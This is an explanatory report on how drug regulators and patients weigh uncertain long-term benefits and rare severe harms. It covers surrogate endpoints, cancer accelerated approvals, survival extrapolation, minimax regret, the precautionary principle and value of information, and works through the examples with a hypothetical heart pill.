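Suppose half of 1,000 people on placebo have high cholesterol and half have low cholesterol. Over ten years, 20% of the high-cholesterol group and 10% of the low-cholesterol group die. A drug moves 300 people from high to low cholesterol, but it also raises blood pressure, which adds 5 percentage points to everyone's risk of dying.

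| | High cholesterol | Low cholesterol | Deaths among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 500 people, 20% die | 500 people, 10% die | 150 |
| Drug, judged by cholesterol alone | 200 people, 20% die | 800 people, 10% die | 120 |
| Drug, including the rise in blood pressure | 200 people, 25% die | 800 people, 15% die | 170 |

The drug causes 20 deaths, though anyone who judged it by cholesterol would expect it to prevent 30. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. Prentice's condition fails here because people on the drug die more often than people on placebo with the same cholesterol.

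A drug can improve a short-term measure and still increase deaths. In a trial of about 15,000 people at high risk of heart disease, the cholesterol drug torcetrapib cut LDL ("bad") cholesterol by a quarter and raised HDL ("good") cholesterol by 72%, but it also raised blood pressure. Ninety-three people on the drug died, compared with 59 who did not take it, and its maker stopped developing it in 2006. In another trial, CAST, drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats also increased deaths.

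The paradox can arise even if a drug acts only through the surrogate. Suppose a drug lowers cholesterol by one unit in 800 people, which saves 1 in 100 of them, and raises it by one unit in 200 frailer people, which kills 10 in 100 of them. Average cholesterol falls by 0.6 units, but the drug saves 8 people and kills 20. Researchers can foresee this only if they know which people are frail, so the condition compares people with the same characteristics.

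### The surrogate index

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early measurements into a single prediction of the final outcome. One intended use is to estimate how job training affects employment many years later without waiting to see it. The method uses two sets of data. The first comes from a short trial and records who got the treatment, along with each participant's characteristics and early measurements. The second covers other people over a longer period and records the same characteristics and early measurements, plus the final outcome. It doesn't need to show who was treated.

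The researchers first use the long-term records to work out the average outcome for people with given characteristics and early measurements. This prediction is the surrogate index:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

Researchers then calculate the index for every person in the short trial. The estimated long-term effect is the average index in the treated group minus the average in the control group.

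For the heart pill, suppose long-term records link each one-unit drop in cholesterol to 1.6 fewer heart attacks per 100 people over ten years, and each 10-point drop in blood pressure to 1.5 fewer. In the trial, the pill lowers cholesterol by one unit but raises blood pressure by 4 points. The estimated effect is 1.6 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 1 heart attack prevented per 100 people over ten years, the figure assumed for middle-risk users. An estimate based on cholesterol alone would be 1.6. Measuring more early effects helps because it leaves fewer ways for a drug to affect the outcome unnoticed.

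The estimate is correct if three conditions hold. The trial must have assigned people to treatment fairly, as a randomised trial does. The early measurements together must meet Prentice's condition. The link between those measurements and the long-term outcome must also be the same in both sets of data, which Athey and colleagues call comparability.

"The Surrogate Index" tests a method for predicting long-term effects from early results, using nine years of data from a Californian job-training programme in four places. It treats one of them, Riverside, as a new short trial by setting aside its long-term results. The other three provide the long-term records, with the information on who received training removed. Employment, earnings and welfare data from the first six quarters were enough to come close to the programme's true effect on employment over nine years. The estimate's standard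 error was 35% smaller than a direct comparison would have given, because the estimate left out variation in later employment that the early data could not predict.

*Orthogonal Learner for Estimating Heterogeneous Long-Term Treatment Effects* (2026) reports that, on the same programme's data, a test of Prentice's condition found a violation with two quarters of early results but no strong evidence against the condition with six or more.

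Researchers could run that test only because they already had the long-term results. With a new drug, nobody has yet observed the long-term outcome in people who took it, so the data can't show whether the condition holds. Athey and colleagues therefore propose building a library of early measurements that have correctly predicted long-term effects in past studies. The job-training test was also fairly easy because early and later employment are the same kind of outcome, and predicting survival from tumour size is harder.

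### When the conditions are in doubt

*When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) points out that treatments often affect outcomes in ways that bypass the surrogate. Much recent research is about what to do when one of the conditions for relying on a surrogate may not hold.

Hidden factors can distort predictions based on long-term records. People who exercise tend to have lower cholesterol, but exercise also protects the heart in other ways, so predictions from records that omit exercise will exaggerate the benefit of lowering cholesterol with a pill. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a version of the index for cases with such hidden factors.

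Liu, Levis and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy*, start from an estimate that doesn't rely on Prentice's condition. If they expect an estimate that uses surrogates to have less total error, counting both bias and random noise, they use that one instead. They illustrate this with an HIV trial. The method needs the final outcome for at least some participants, so it can make a long trial more precise but can't replace it. Their example of a doubtful surrogate is amyloid plaque, a protein deposit in the brain. The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab received accelerated approval because it reduced this plaque, although its two large trials conflicted on whether it helped patients.

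Researchers can also compare whole experiments instead of individual people. In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) used data from 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash, where they found signs that both Prentice's condition and comparability failed. They predict a new experiment's effect on day 55 from its first 20 days by finding past experiments with similar early effects and looking at their effects on day 55.

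To test whether a surrogate predicts survival, researchers can pool past trials and check whether the drugs that improved the surrogate most also improved survival most. For cancer drugs, the link between the usual surrogates and survival is only weak to moderate.

### What online companies have learned

Online companies have a lot of practice predicting long-term effects from short experiments, and large ones run at least 10,000 experiments a year. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The experts agreed that there is "no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment", even if a company can run only a few. All their cases come from digital services such as search engines and video sites, so none of their figures apply directly to medicine.

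In 200 Netflix tests, the direction of an effect usually lasted, and the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The size of an effect changes more. For example, a feature at Pinterest raised daily use by 7% at first and by 2.5% later.

Early results do sometimes reverse, though rarely. For example, Facebook turned off some of its filters against low-quality posts, such as clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month those users were more active than others, but after two years they were less active.

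Two of the workshop's warnings seem just as relevant to drugs. Participants generally agreed that a surrogate works only for experiments of the same kind. Similarly, the long record of statins shows that lowering cholesterol with a statin prevents heart attacks, but it is weaker evidence about a drug that lowers cholesterol in another way, as torcetrapib showed. The second warning is that companies, including drug companies, tend to stop experiments with very bad early results, so they have few long-term records of failures to check a surrogate against.

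### Cancer drugs approved on early measurements

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992 so that patients could get drugs for serious diseases sooner. A drug qualifies if it improves a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. For cancer drugs, the surrogate is usually the response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. Afterwards, either the FDA converts the approval to a regular one or the drug loses it. Drugs often have several approvals, one for each use.

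*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) covers 90 accelerated approvals. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (2024) covers 46 with more than five years of follow-up, and RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported a breakdown of their benefits. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) and *Assessing outcomes emerging after conversion to regular approval for cancer drug indications* (Tibau, Romano and colleagues, 2025) count benefits only among approvals that the FDA had converted to regular approval.

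| Study | Approvals counted | Longer survival | Better quality of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naci and colleagues | 90 accelerated, 2012–2020 | 27 (30%) | Not counted |
| *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* | 46 accelerated, 2013–2017 | 14 (30%) | 13 (28%) |
| Tibau, Hwang and colleagues | 102 converted, 1992–2022 | 34 (33%) | 14 of the 35 whose trials reported it |
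| Tibau, Romano and colleagues | 77 converted, 1992–2021 | 25 (32%) at conversion, 32 (42%) after a median of five more years | 9 (12%) at conversion, 13 (17%) later |

About a third of these approvals have led to evidence of longer survival. In the 2024 study, 20 of the 46 (43%) improved survival, quality of life or both.

Of the remaining approvals in Naci and colleagues' count, trials found no survival benefit for 30. The effect on survival is unknown for the other 33, often because the trial had no comparison group or too few patients had died. Among all 57 approvals where the effect is known, 47% extended life. Trials can also miss a real gain if patients in the control group switch to the new drug when their cancer gets worse.

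Tibau, Romano and colleagues identified 52 approvals that the FDA had converted to regular approval without evidence of longer survival. Only 7 gained that evidence later. A patient therefore can't take regular approval as proof that a drug extends life.

The gains were also uneven. Naci and colleagues estimate that early access gave older Americans on Medicare, the public insurance programme, about 76,000 extra years of life by 2022. Three approvals, all involving immunotherapies for melanoma or lung cancer, accounted for 68% of that. Ten approvals gave patients at least six extra months of life on average, and four are estimated to have shortened lives.

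How quickly the confirmatory trial finishes is a clue to whether a drug has lasting benefit. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues found that drugs with a survival benefit took a median of 2.2 years to reach regular approval, compared with 3.7 years for the others. So doctors have some reason to doubt a drug that has been on sale for five years with no confirmed benefit.

*Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports more positive results. Patients in ordinary care did better on most of the accelerated-approval drugs studied than on existing treatments for solid tumours. Three of the four researchers work for Genentech, which sells cancer drugs. The larger problem is that the patients were not randomly assigned, so doctors may have given the new drugs to fitter people.

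The FDA now relies on surrogates more than it used to. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes a study of 385 cancer drug approvals. From 2006–2010 to 2021–2025, the share based mainly on response rate rose from 10% to 43%, while the share based on survival fell from 40% to 19%. Most of the recent approvals based on surrogates were regular from the start, so they didn't require a confirmatory trial as accelerated approvals do.

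### Projecting two years of survival over a lifetime

Even when a trial measures survival, it usually ends while many patients are still alive. Health insurers want to know how many years of life a drug adds in total, so analysts fit a curve to the trial's results and extend it.

Suppose 200 people get a new cancer drug and 200 get standard treatment. After two years, 60% of those on the drug and 40% of those on standard treatment are alive. The simplest survival curve assumes a constant hazard h, so the share alive after t years is e^(−ht). Fitting this curve to the two-year results gives h = 0.255 a year for the drug and 0.458 for standard treatment.

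Another analyst might suppose that the drug cures 30% of patients and the others die at a constant rate:

S(t) = 0.30 + 0.70 × e^(−0.424t)

The hazard for the whole group then falls over time, because cured patients make up a growing share of the survivors. A third analyst might assume that the drug stops working after two years and the hazard rises to that of standard treatment. The table shows the share of patients alive under each assumption.

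| Years since starting | Standard treatment | Drug, constant hazard | Drug, falling hazard | Drug, benefit ends at year two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 77% | 76% | 77% |
| 2 | 40% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 10% | 28% | 38% | 15% |
| 10 | 1% | 8% | 31% | 2% |
| Average years of life gained by year ten | | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.7 |

During the trial, the constant-hazard and falling-hazard curves are never more than two percentage points apart, or about three patients out of 200. Chance typically shifts the share alive at one year by about three points in a group that size, so the difference is too small to detect in the trial. The third curve is identical to the first until the trial ends. By year ten, the estimated gain varies more than threefold depending on the curve.

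Naci and colleagues assumed a constant hazard because they had only summary results from most trials. This assumption is reasonable over a few years but could understate the gain from immunotherapies, which keep some patients alive for a very long time.

The choice of curve also affects what insurers are willing to pay. In the example above, switching from a falling to a constant hazard raises the cost per year of life gained by about 70%. In *How Sensitive is Sensitivity Analysis?*, Bae, Lee and Bae (2022) examined 50 applications from drug companies to South Korea's national insurer. When companies tried a different method of extending the results, the cost per unit of health gained changed by a median of 11.8%. Bae and colleagues cite a study using hypothetical data in which the change was 46.2%, and they question whether the companies tested a wide enough range. Eight applications that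 had fitted survival curves tested no alternative.

### Why benefits fade, or seem to

Some benefits wear off. Tumours evolve resistance to drugs, and the effect of a gene therapy can decline as cells lose the new gene or stop using it. Roctavian, a gene therapy for haemophilia A, gives liver cells a gene for a clotting protein that patients lack. In its main trial, the average activity of that protein roughly halved during the second year, although patients still bled much less than before treatment. The FDA declined to approve Roctavian in 2020, asked for two years of data, and approved it in 2023.

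A benefit can also appear to fade when it hasn't. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 patients are frail and have a 50% chance of dying each year, and the other 800 have a 2% chance. A drug halves the risk for everyone, for as long as they take it. In the first year, the death rate on the drug is half the rate on placebo. By the fourth year it is 95% of the placebo rate, because most of the frail patients on placebo have died, while many of those on the drug are still alive and at high risk. A researcher who looked only at the fourth year would conclude the drug had stopped working.

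Other benefits last longer than the treatment. Osimertinib (Tagrisso) is a pill for lung cancer with an EGFR gene mutation. The FDA approved it for use after surgery in 2020 because it delayed the cancer's return, before anyone knew whether these patients would live longer. Patients in the trial took it for up to three years. The Cancer Letter's *Tagrisso increased OS in early-stage EGFR-mutated lung cancer* (2026) reports that they still had a survival advantage over the placebo group after eight years.

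### How projections compared with later results

Bae and colleagues note that researchers seldom go back to check their projections. Ferreira, Claggett and colleagues (2022) did so in *Within trial comparison of survival time projections from short‐term follow‐up*, using four trials in heart disease and diabetes whose investigators kept following the participants after the trial ended.

The method measures survival by participants' ages instead of by time since treatment began. A person who joins at 55 and stays for three years provides data on the risk of dying at 55, 56 and 57, and another who joins at 58 provides data for the next few years. Researchers can multiply the yearly chances of survival together to build a survival curve into old age without following anyone for that long. The table compares the projected gain in survival for a person of median age, about 60, with the gain the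 investigators later observed among all participants.

| Trial and treatment | Median follow-up used for the projection | Projected gain | Observed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCD-HeFT, implanted defibrillator | 3.4 years | +1.2 years | +1.4 years |
| SCD-HeFT, the heart drug amiodarone | 3.4 years | +0.5 years | +1.3 years |
| SOLVD, the heart drug enalapril | 2.8 years | +0.3 years | +0.8 years |
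| STICH, heart bypass surgery | 4.9 years | −1.3 years | +1.4 years |
| ACCORD, intensive control of blood sugar | 4.9 years | −0.1 years | 0 |

None of the projections was too optimistic, and the one for bypass surgery predicted harm when the long-term result was a benefit. Surgery kills some patients in the first weeks and protects the rest for years, so a short trial records all of the early harm but only part of the benefit. The observed gains for the drugs may be too low, because some patients on placebo could have started taking the drug once the trial ended.

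Ferreira and colleagues say the projections generally matched the later results, which is generous. For STICH, they point to the projected gain of 2.4 years for 53-year-olds and to later evidence that younger patients benefited more from surgery. But 67-year-olds also had a projected gain, of 1.8 years, and it is hard to see why surgery would shorten lives only at around 60. The swings between ages are probably noise, since the margins of error were wide. For SOLVD, the projection at the median age ranged from a loss of 0.9 years to a gain of 1.6.

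The method also can't detect a benefit that fades with use. The 67-year-olds in SOLVD had typically been in the trial for under three years, so their results are a poor guide to how well enalapril works at 67 for someone who started it at 53.

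## How should rare but severe harms weigh in the decision?

The heart pill will probably prevent heart attacks and probably won't cause cancer, but a cancer could be worse than the heart attack the pill prevents. The usual way to weigh a likely benefit against an unlikely but severe harm is to calculate expected value, by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. This gives some users of the pill a clear answer, but for others the answer depends on how they treat a probability that nobody knows well.

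### The same risk for three users

In earlier examples, a harmful pill gave cancer to 10 of every 1,000 users over thirty years. Suppose instead that a harmful pill would give cancer to 10 of every 1,000 users each year from the third year onwards. The doctor still estimates a 2% chance that the pill is harmful, based on comparing it with other drugs. The expected harm is then 0.02 × 10, or 0.2 cancers per 1,000 users in each of those years.

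The table subtracts that from the heart attacks prevented, treating a cancer and a heart attack as equally bad. The last two columns show how probable the harm must be before a user should refuse the pill, first with equal weights and then with a cancer counting as five heart attacks.

| User | Heart attacks prevented per 1,000 a year | Net benefit at a 2% chance of harm | Refuse above (equal weights) | Refuse above (cancer counts five times) |
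|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 5 | +4.8 | 50% | 10% |
| Middle-risk | 1 | +0.8 | 10% | 2% |
| Low-risk | 0.1 | −0.1 | 1% | 0.2% |

The three users can agree on every fact about the pill and still be right to choose differently. If b is the number of heart attacks prevented and a cancer is as bad as w heart attacks, the break-even probability is b/(10 × w). A middle-risk user breaks even if they think a cancer is five times as bad as a heart attack. A high-risk user should refuse only if they think it is more than 25 times as bad, and a low-risk user should accept only if they think it is less than half as bad.

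Patients can choose these weights for themselves, but researchers have also estimated how severe diseases are. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) use American figures on deaths and disability to calculate severity scores between 0 and 1. The score is 0.12 for ischaemic heart disease, 0.21 for leukaemia and 0.71 for pancreatic cancer. On that scale, the middle-risk user should take the pill if the possible harm is leukaemia, which is less than twice as bad as heart disease, but refuse it if the harm is pancreatic cancer, which is about six times as bad. The scores are rough, since they cover everyone with heart disease and not only people who have had a heart attack. Still, "a 2% chance of causing cancer" is too vague to decide on, because the choice can depend on the type of cancer.

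### When the average may not be enough

Many people are risk-averse, meaning they prefer a certain moderate loss to a gamble with the same average loss. For a single patient, the severity weight already allows for this, because someone who dreads cancer will give it more weight. Uncertainty about the rate of harm also doesn't change that patient's chances if the average rate is the same. If there is a 2% chance that the pill gives cancer to 1 user in 100 each year, and otherwise it causes none, the patient has a 1 in 5,000 chance of getting cancer from it next year, the same as if it were certain to give cancer to 1 user in 5,000.

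Yet people often treat the two differently. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Most people choose the urn with the known mixture when drawing a red ball wins a prize, and most still choose it when a black ball wins, although the other urn cannot be short of both colours. Economists call this dislike of unknown odds ambiguity aversion. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, follows Ellsberg in using "ambiguity" for situations where people can list what might be true but cannot credibly assign probabilities to the possibilities.

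The doctor's 2% resembles the second urn because it is a weighted average of three very different figures, 0.2%, 1% and 16%, and the weights were a judgement. It is still better to state a probability, as a Bayesian would argue, because anyone who takes or refuses the pill is acting as if the probability were above or below some value. But a doctor can also check whether the answer changes anywhere in the range. For high-risk users the net benefit lies between +3.4 and +5.0, so they should take the pill even though the probability is unsettled. The net benefit runs from −0.6 to +1.0 for middle-risk users and from −1.5 to +0.1 for low-risk users, so the right choice for these two groups depends on the probability.

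A small, unmeasured chance of severe harm can also account for most of the expected harm. Suppose there is a further 1 in 1,000 chance that the pill gives cancer to a fifth of its users every year once the cancers start. That adds 0.2 expected cancers per 1,000 users a year, doubling the total. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, it adds only 0.02, and if it is 1 in 100, it adds 2, which is enough to make middle-risk users refuse the pill. A six-month trial can't distinguish between these possibilities.

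None of the 548 drugs in the American count of boxed warnings and withdrawals caused such extreme harm, which doctors would almost certainly have noticed. By the rule of three, the chance that a new drug would cause it is below about 1 in 180, and probably far below. A pill also can't harm more people than take it, which limits the worst case.

### Minimax regret

People who don't trust any single probability can use a different rule, minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage suggested in 1951. The economist Charles Manski has applied it to medical treatment for two decades. Regret is the amount by which a choice turns out worse than the best choice would have been. In symbols, if w(c, s) is how well choice c turns out when the truth is s, then

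regret of c in s = max over d of w(d, s) − w(c, s)

The doctor finds the largest regret each choice could produce and picks the choice for which that figure is smallest.

Suppose a middle-risk user's doctor will say only that the pill is either harmless or harmful. If the user takes it and it is harmful, it prevents 1 heart attack and causes 10 cancers per 1,000 people a year, so the regret is 9. If the user refuses and it is harmless, the regret is 1. Refusing has the smaller maximum regret, although the pill had the higher expected value by 0.8. For low-risk users the figures are 9.9 and 0.1, so they should refuse too. For high-risk users both figures are 5, so the choices tie.

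Those answers would be the same if the chance of harm were two in a million, so used this way the rule ignores everything the doctor knows about how likely the harm is. It works better when the doctor gives a range. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) restates Manski's earlier result that a clinician who knows only the limits of a probability should compare the midpoint of the range with the break-even probability. Here the range runs from 0.2% to 16%, so its midpoint is 8.1%. That is below the break-even points for high-risk users (50%) and middle-risk users (10%), but above the one for low-risk users (1%).

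The table also includes maximin, a more cautious rule that picks the choice with the best worst outcome.

| Rule | Assumed chance that the pill is harmful | High-risk | Middle-risk | Low-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 2% | Take | Take | Refuse |
| Minimax regret | Between 0.2% and 16% | Take | Take | Refuse |
| Maximin | Between 0.2% and 16% | Take | Refuse | Refuse |
| Minimax regret | Between 0% and 100% | Tie | Refuse | Refuse |

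With the range, minimax regret happens to agree with expected value, but only narrowly. If a cancer is one and a half times as bad as a heart attack, the middle-risk user's break-even point falls to 6.7%. Expected value still favours the pill because 2% is below that point, but minimax regret now favours refusing because 8.1% is above it.

Maximin ranks choices only by their worst possible outcomes, ignoring what the patient gives up by refusing a drug. Almost any new drug could turn out worse than the old treatment, so a doctor who followed maximin would refuse nearly all of them. Minimax regret is more sensible because it counts a missed benefit as a loss.

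Its weakness is that it depends only on the ends of the range. If one adviser persuades the doctor to raise the top from 16% to 25%, the midpoint becomes 12.6% and the middle-risk user should refuse, even if nobody thinks 25% is likely. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* offers a partial remedy by multiplying the regret in each possible state by a number for how fully that state belongs on the list. If a cancer is again one and a half times as bad as a heart attack, taking the pill has a maximum regret of 1.4 and refusing it has a maximum regret of 0.97. Giving the 16% figure a weight of one half reduces the 1.4 to 0.7, so the user should take the pill. The doctor then has to defend that weight, which is nearly as hard as defending a probability.

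### One patient and a million patients

A health service choosing for many people can divide them between treatments, which a single patient cannot do. Manski (2007), in *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval*, illustrates this with an imaginary virus, x-pox, that kills everyone who doesn't receive the right treatment. There are two treatments, nobody knows which one works, and nobody can take both. Giving each treatment to half the population ensures that half survive and rules out the possibility that everyone dies.

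For a new drug against a treatment with a known result, the share of patients who should get the new drug under minimax regret is

(best case − known result) / (best case − worst case)

Relative to a known result of zero, the pill's effect on middle-risk users ranges from −0.6 to +0.98 per 1,000 people a year, so 62% of them should get it. This limits the largest possible regret to 0.37, compared with 0.6 if all of them take it. The share is 5% for low-risk users and 100% for high-risk users, who benefit even in the worst case.

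Many people object to splitting patients between treatments because they think similar patients should get the same one. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, Manski (2025) replies that a random draw gives everyone the same chance, although he accepts that people end up with different treatments. This reply is more convincing for a pill with doubtful merits than for x-pox, where splitting the population means that half of it will certainly die. A planner who thought one x-pox treatment was 60% likely to work would save more people on average by giving it to everyone, but would also be accepting a 40% chance that nobody survives, which most people would probably reject.

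The x-pox case is extreme because everyone shares the same error, and new drugs are similar. If a million middle-risk people take the heart pill, it prevents about 1,000 heart attacks a year, and the expected number of cancers is 200 a year from year three. If each person's cancer risk were independent of everyone else's, the yearly total would nearly always fall between 170 and 230. But they all take the same pill, so there is a 98% chance that it causes no cancers and a 2% chance that it causes about 10,000 a year. Each user's risk is the same whether the risks are independent or shared.

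Whether a government should worry more about the second case is a matter of values. A cancer is as bad for the person who has it whether or not 9,999 others have one, but 10,000 extra cases a year could overwhelm hospitals and turn people against other medicines. If there are several drugs for the same condition, governments can easily reduce the chance of so many cases by dividing patients among them. If half of the million took an unrelated pill with the same benefits and the same 2% risk, the expected number of cancers would still be 200. The chance of 10,000 a year would fall from 2% to 0.04%, though the chance of 5,000 would be about 4%.

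### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting before anyone has proved harm. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations summit in 1992, contains a weak form of it: where damage could be serious or irreversible, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures (quoted in Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014, *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*). Few people object to this form, which would let a regulator restrict the heart pill because of a laboratory finding, without waiting for patients to fall ill.

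The strong form of the precautionary principle reverses the Kehoe principle, under which a product stays on sale until critics prove harm. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) describes the strong form as putting the burden of proof on whoever creates a risk, and requiring regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. The heart pill's maker would have to show that the pill doesn't cause late cancers, which would take more than fifteen years for a cancer that takes fifteen years to appear. Over that time, a million high-risk people without the pill would have about 75,000 heart attacks that it could have prevented.

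Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argues that the strong form of the precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so a rule against creating risks forbids all of them. In *Paralyzing Principle*, he accepts that it can make sense to pay to avoid a small chance of disaster, as people do when they buy insurance. But refusing the heart pill is different, because refusing brings a risk of its own.

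Sachs answers in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* that shifting the burden of proof makes companies investigate their products before anyone gets hurt, and doesn't require eliminating all risk or ignoring trade-offs. He and Sunstein are partly arguing about different things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* distinguishes rules for choosing actions from procedures such as reversing the burden of proof. Sunstein's objection is powerful against a rule for choosing actions, but Sachs is defending a procedure. Drug law already follows that procedure, since companies must test a drug before they may sell it. The hard question about late harms is how much testing is enough, and the procedure doesn't settle it.

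Taleb and colleagues apply a very strict version of the precautionary principle, but only to harms that can spread through a whole system and end in ruin, meaning a loss from which the system can't recover, such as human extinction. They argue that repeated small risks of ruin add up. If a society keeps taking risks that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending it, the chance that it has ended is 63% after 10,000 of them and over 99% after 50,000. They treat the harm of ruin as infinite, so no finite benefit can justify even a small chance of it.

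They classify most drug disasters, including thalidomide and rofecoxib, as local because the drugs injured the people who took them, or their unborn children, and the injuries did not spread from person to person. They also explicitly exclude vaccination and antibiotics used on a limited scale from their principle. For harms of this kind they recommend ordinary weighing of risks and benefits, so people who cite them as a reason to refuse a new pill are misreading them.

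A few medical treatments can harm people who never agreed to them. The weakened virus in the oral polio vaccine can spread between people where few are immune, and it occasionally regains the ability to paralyse. Heavy use of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria that infect people who never took the drugs. Neither treatment threatens humanity's survival, but a calculation that counts only the patient leaves out the risk to others.

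The philosopher Daniel Steel proposes a more flexible version of the principle in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. Each version specifies how serious a harm must be, how much people must know about it, and what precaution follows. The precaution must also be proportional, meaning that it is consistent (the same version doesn't also forbid it) and efficient (regulators prefer the less costly of the consistent precautions).

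Suppose this version of the rule says regulators should stop an action if scientists have good reason to think it could cause at least 1 serious illness per 1,000 people a year. The heart pill could cause 10 cancers, so the rule seems to require a ban. But a ban would cause 5 heart attacks per 1,000 high-risk people a year and 1 per 1,000 middle-risk people, so the rule also forbids a ban for these groups. For low-risk people, a ban would cause only 0.1 heart attacks, so the rule doesn't contradict itself. The rule would allow regular cancer checks.

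This answers Sunstein's objection, because the risks of inaction now count. The result still depends on the threshold. If it were 2 illnesses per 1,000, a ban would be consistent for middle-risk people as well. In Steel's version, the probability of the cancer also makes no difference once scientists have good enough reason to think it possible.

### Errors of approval and errors of delay

A regulator can err by approving a drug that does more harm than good, or by refusing or delaying one that would have helped. Officials tend to get more blame for the first error because people injured by an approved drug can be identified and often hire lawyers, while nobody can say who died because a good drug arrived a year late. If a regulator delays the heart pill by a year, a million high-risk people have about 5,000 extra heart attacks. From the third year of use, the delay prevents an average of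 200 cancers for each year on the pill.

Manski points out in his 2007 paper that a wrongful refusal is usually permanent, because nobody takes the drug afterwards and so no further evidence appears, whereas regulators can sometimes correct a wrongful approval because doctors see what happens to patients. This is a good argument against refusing lightly, but it is weaker for late harms such as the DES cancers, which doctors discover only after many people have been exposed. Regulators are not only pressed to be cautious, since companies and patient groups have often pushed for faster approval.

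The usual statistical threshold, which gives a useless drug a 2.5% chance of appearing to work, ignores whether it is worse to approve a useless drug or reject a useful one. In his 2026 paper, Manski argues that the theory of testing doesn't justify the standard error rates or their use for every disease. He would multiply the probability of each error by the loss it causes, which is how regret is calculated in a trial.

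Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, do a similar calculation to find the significance threshold that minimises the total expected harm from approving useless drugs with side effects and rejecting effective ones. For pancreatic cancer, which has no good treatment, the best threshold is between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the usual one. For prostate cancer it is between 1.2% and 1.5%, which is stricter than usual. In the 2015 working paper, Montazerhodjat and Lo put the best threshold at 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 1.3% for diabetes.

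The size of the difference comes from the severity scores. The score for side effects from a useless drug is 0.07 per patient for every disease. The score for missing an effective drug is 0.71 per patient with pancreatic cancer, ten times as high, and 0.05 per patient with prostate cancer. In the working paper, a pancreatic cancer trial result that barely passes is about ten times as likely if the drug is useless as if it works. Someone who gave the drug a 50% chance of working before the trial would then give it a 9% chance, and the regulator would still approve it.

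For a dying patient with no alternative, that can be reasonable. But the calculation assumes that half of all drugs entering these trials work. If only 1 in 10 did, nearly three-quarters of the drugs that passed at the looser threshold would be useless, and the best threshold would be stricter. The single figure for side effects also represents rare late harms poorly, because it comes from the known injuries of existing medicine and counts against a drug only when the drug doesn't work. The model therefore doesn't account for a drug that works but causes cancer ten years later.

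Regulators could adopt the general idea without these particular numbers, but so far they have moved cautiously. The FDA's January 2026 draft on Bayesian trials covers evidence of safety as well as effectiveness. However, *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials*, a 2026 comment on the draft, notes that the draft's first proposed design approach still holds the rate of false approvals at a set level.

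Regulators and the bodies that advise health insurers also have different concerns about new drugs. *Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Vreman, Naci and colleagues, 2020) compared how the two groups assessed the same 33 drugs. The FDA raised doubts about safety for 94% of the uses examined and its European counterpart for 85%, compared with 59% and 53% for the advisory bodies. The advisory bodies asked far more often how a drug compared with existing treatments, raising this for 100% of uses in the United States and 88% in Europe, while the regulators did so for 12% and 32%. The advisory bodies also raised more doubts about long-term outcomes.

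A rare harm weighs more heavily against a new treatment when an existing one already provides most of the benefit. Suppose the new pill would prevent 1 heart attack per 1,000 middle-risk users, and an older drug with a long safety record would prevent 0.9. The new pill then prevents only 0.1 more per 1,000, the same benefit low-risk users get from it, and a 2% chance of the cancer is enough to make the older drug the better choice.

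## Should one act now, wait, or act while collecting more data?

A middle-risk user with no older drug to turn to should take the heart pill if the best available estimate is a 2% chance of a late cancer. But researchers may find out within a few years whether the pill is harmful. The user could wait for their answer, or start now and stop if the pill proves harmful.

### What better knowledge is worth

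Economists use the term "value of information" for the expected gain from learning something before or while making a decision. For the heart pill, the calculation starts in the third year of use, when a harmful pill would begin to cause cancers. From then on, the pill prevents 1 heart attack per 1,000 middle-risk users a year and causes 0.2 cancers on average, a net benefit of 0.8.

Suppose a perfect test could show whether the pill is harmful. If it is harmless, which has a 98% chance, users take it and gain 1. If it is harmful, they refuse it and gain nothing. The average is

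0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.98

The test avoids another 0.98 − 0.80 = 0.18 serious events per 1,000 users a year, or 180 per million, and no real study can add more than that. Waiting a year for the result means failing to avoid about 800 events per million users. Better decisions would make up for that loss after about four and a half years, but only if users could not have learned the same thing while taking the pill.

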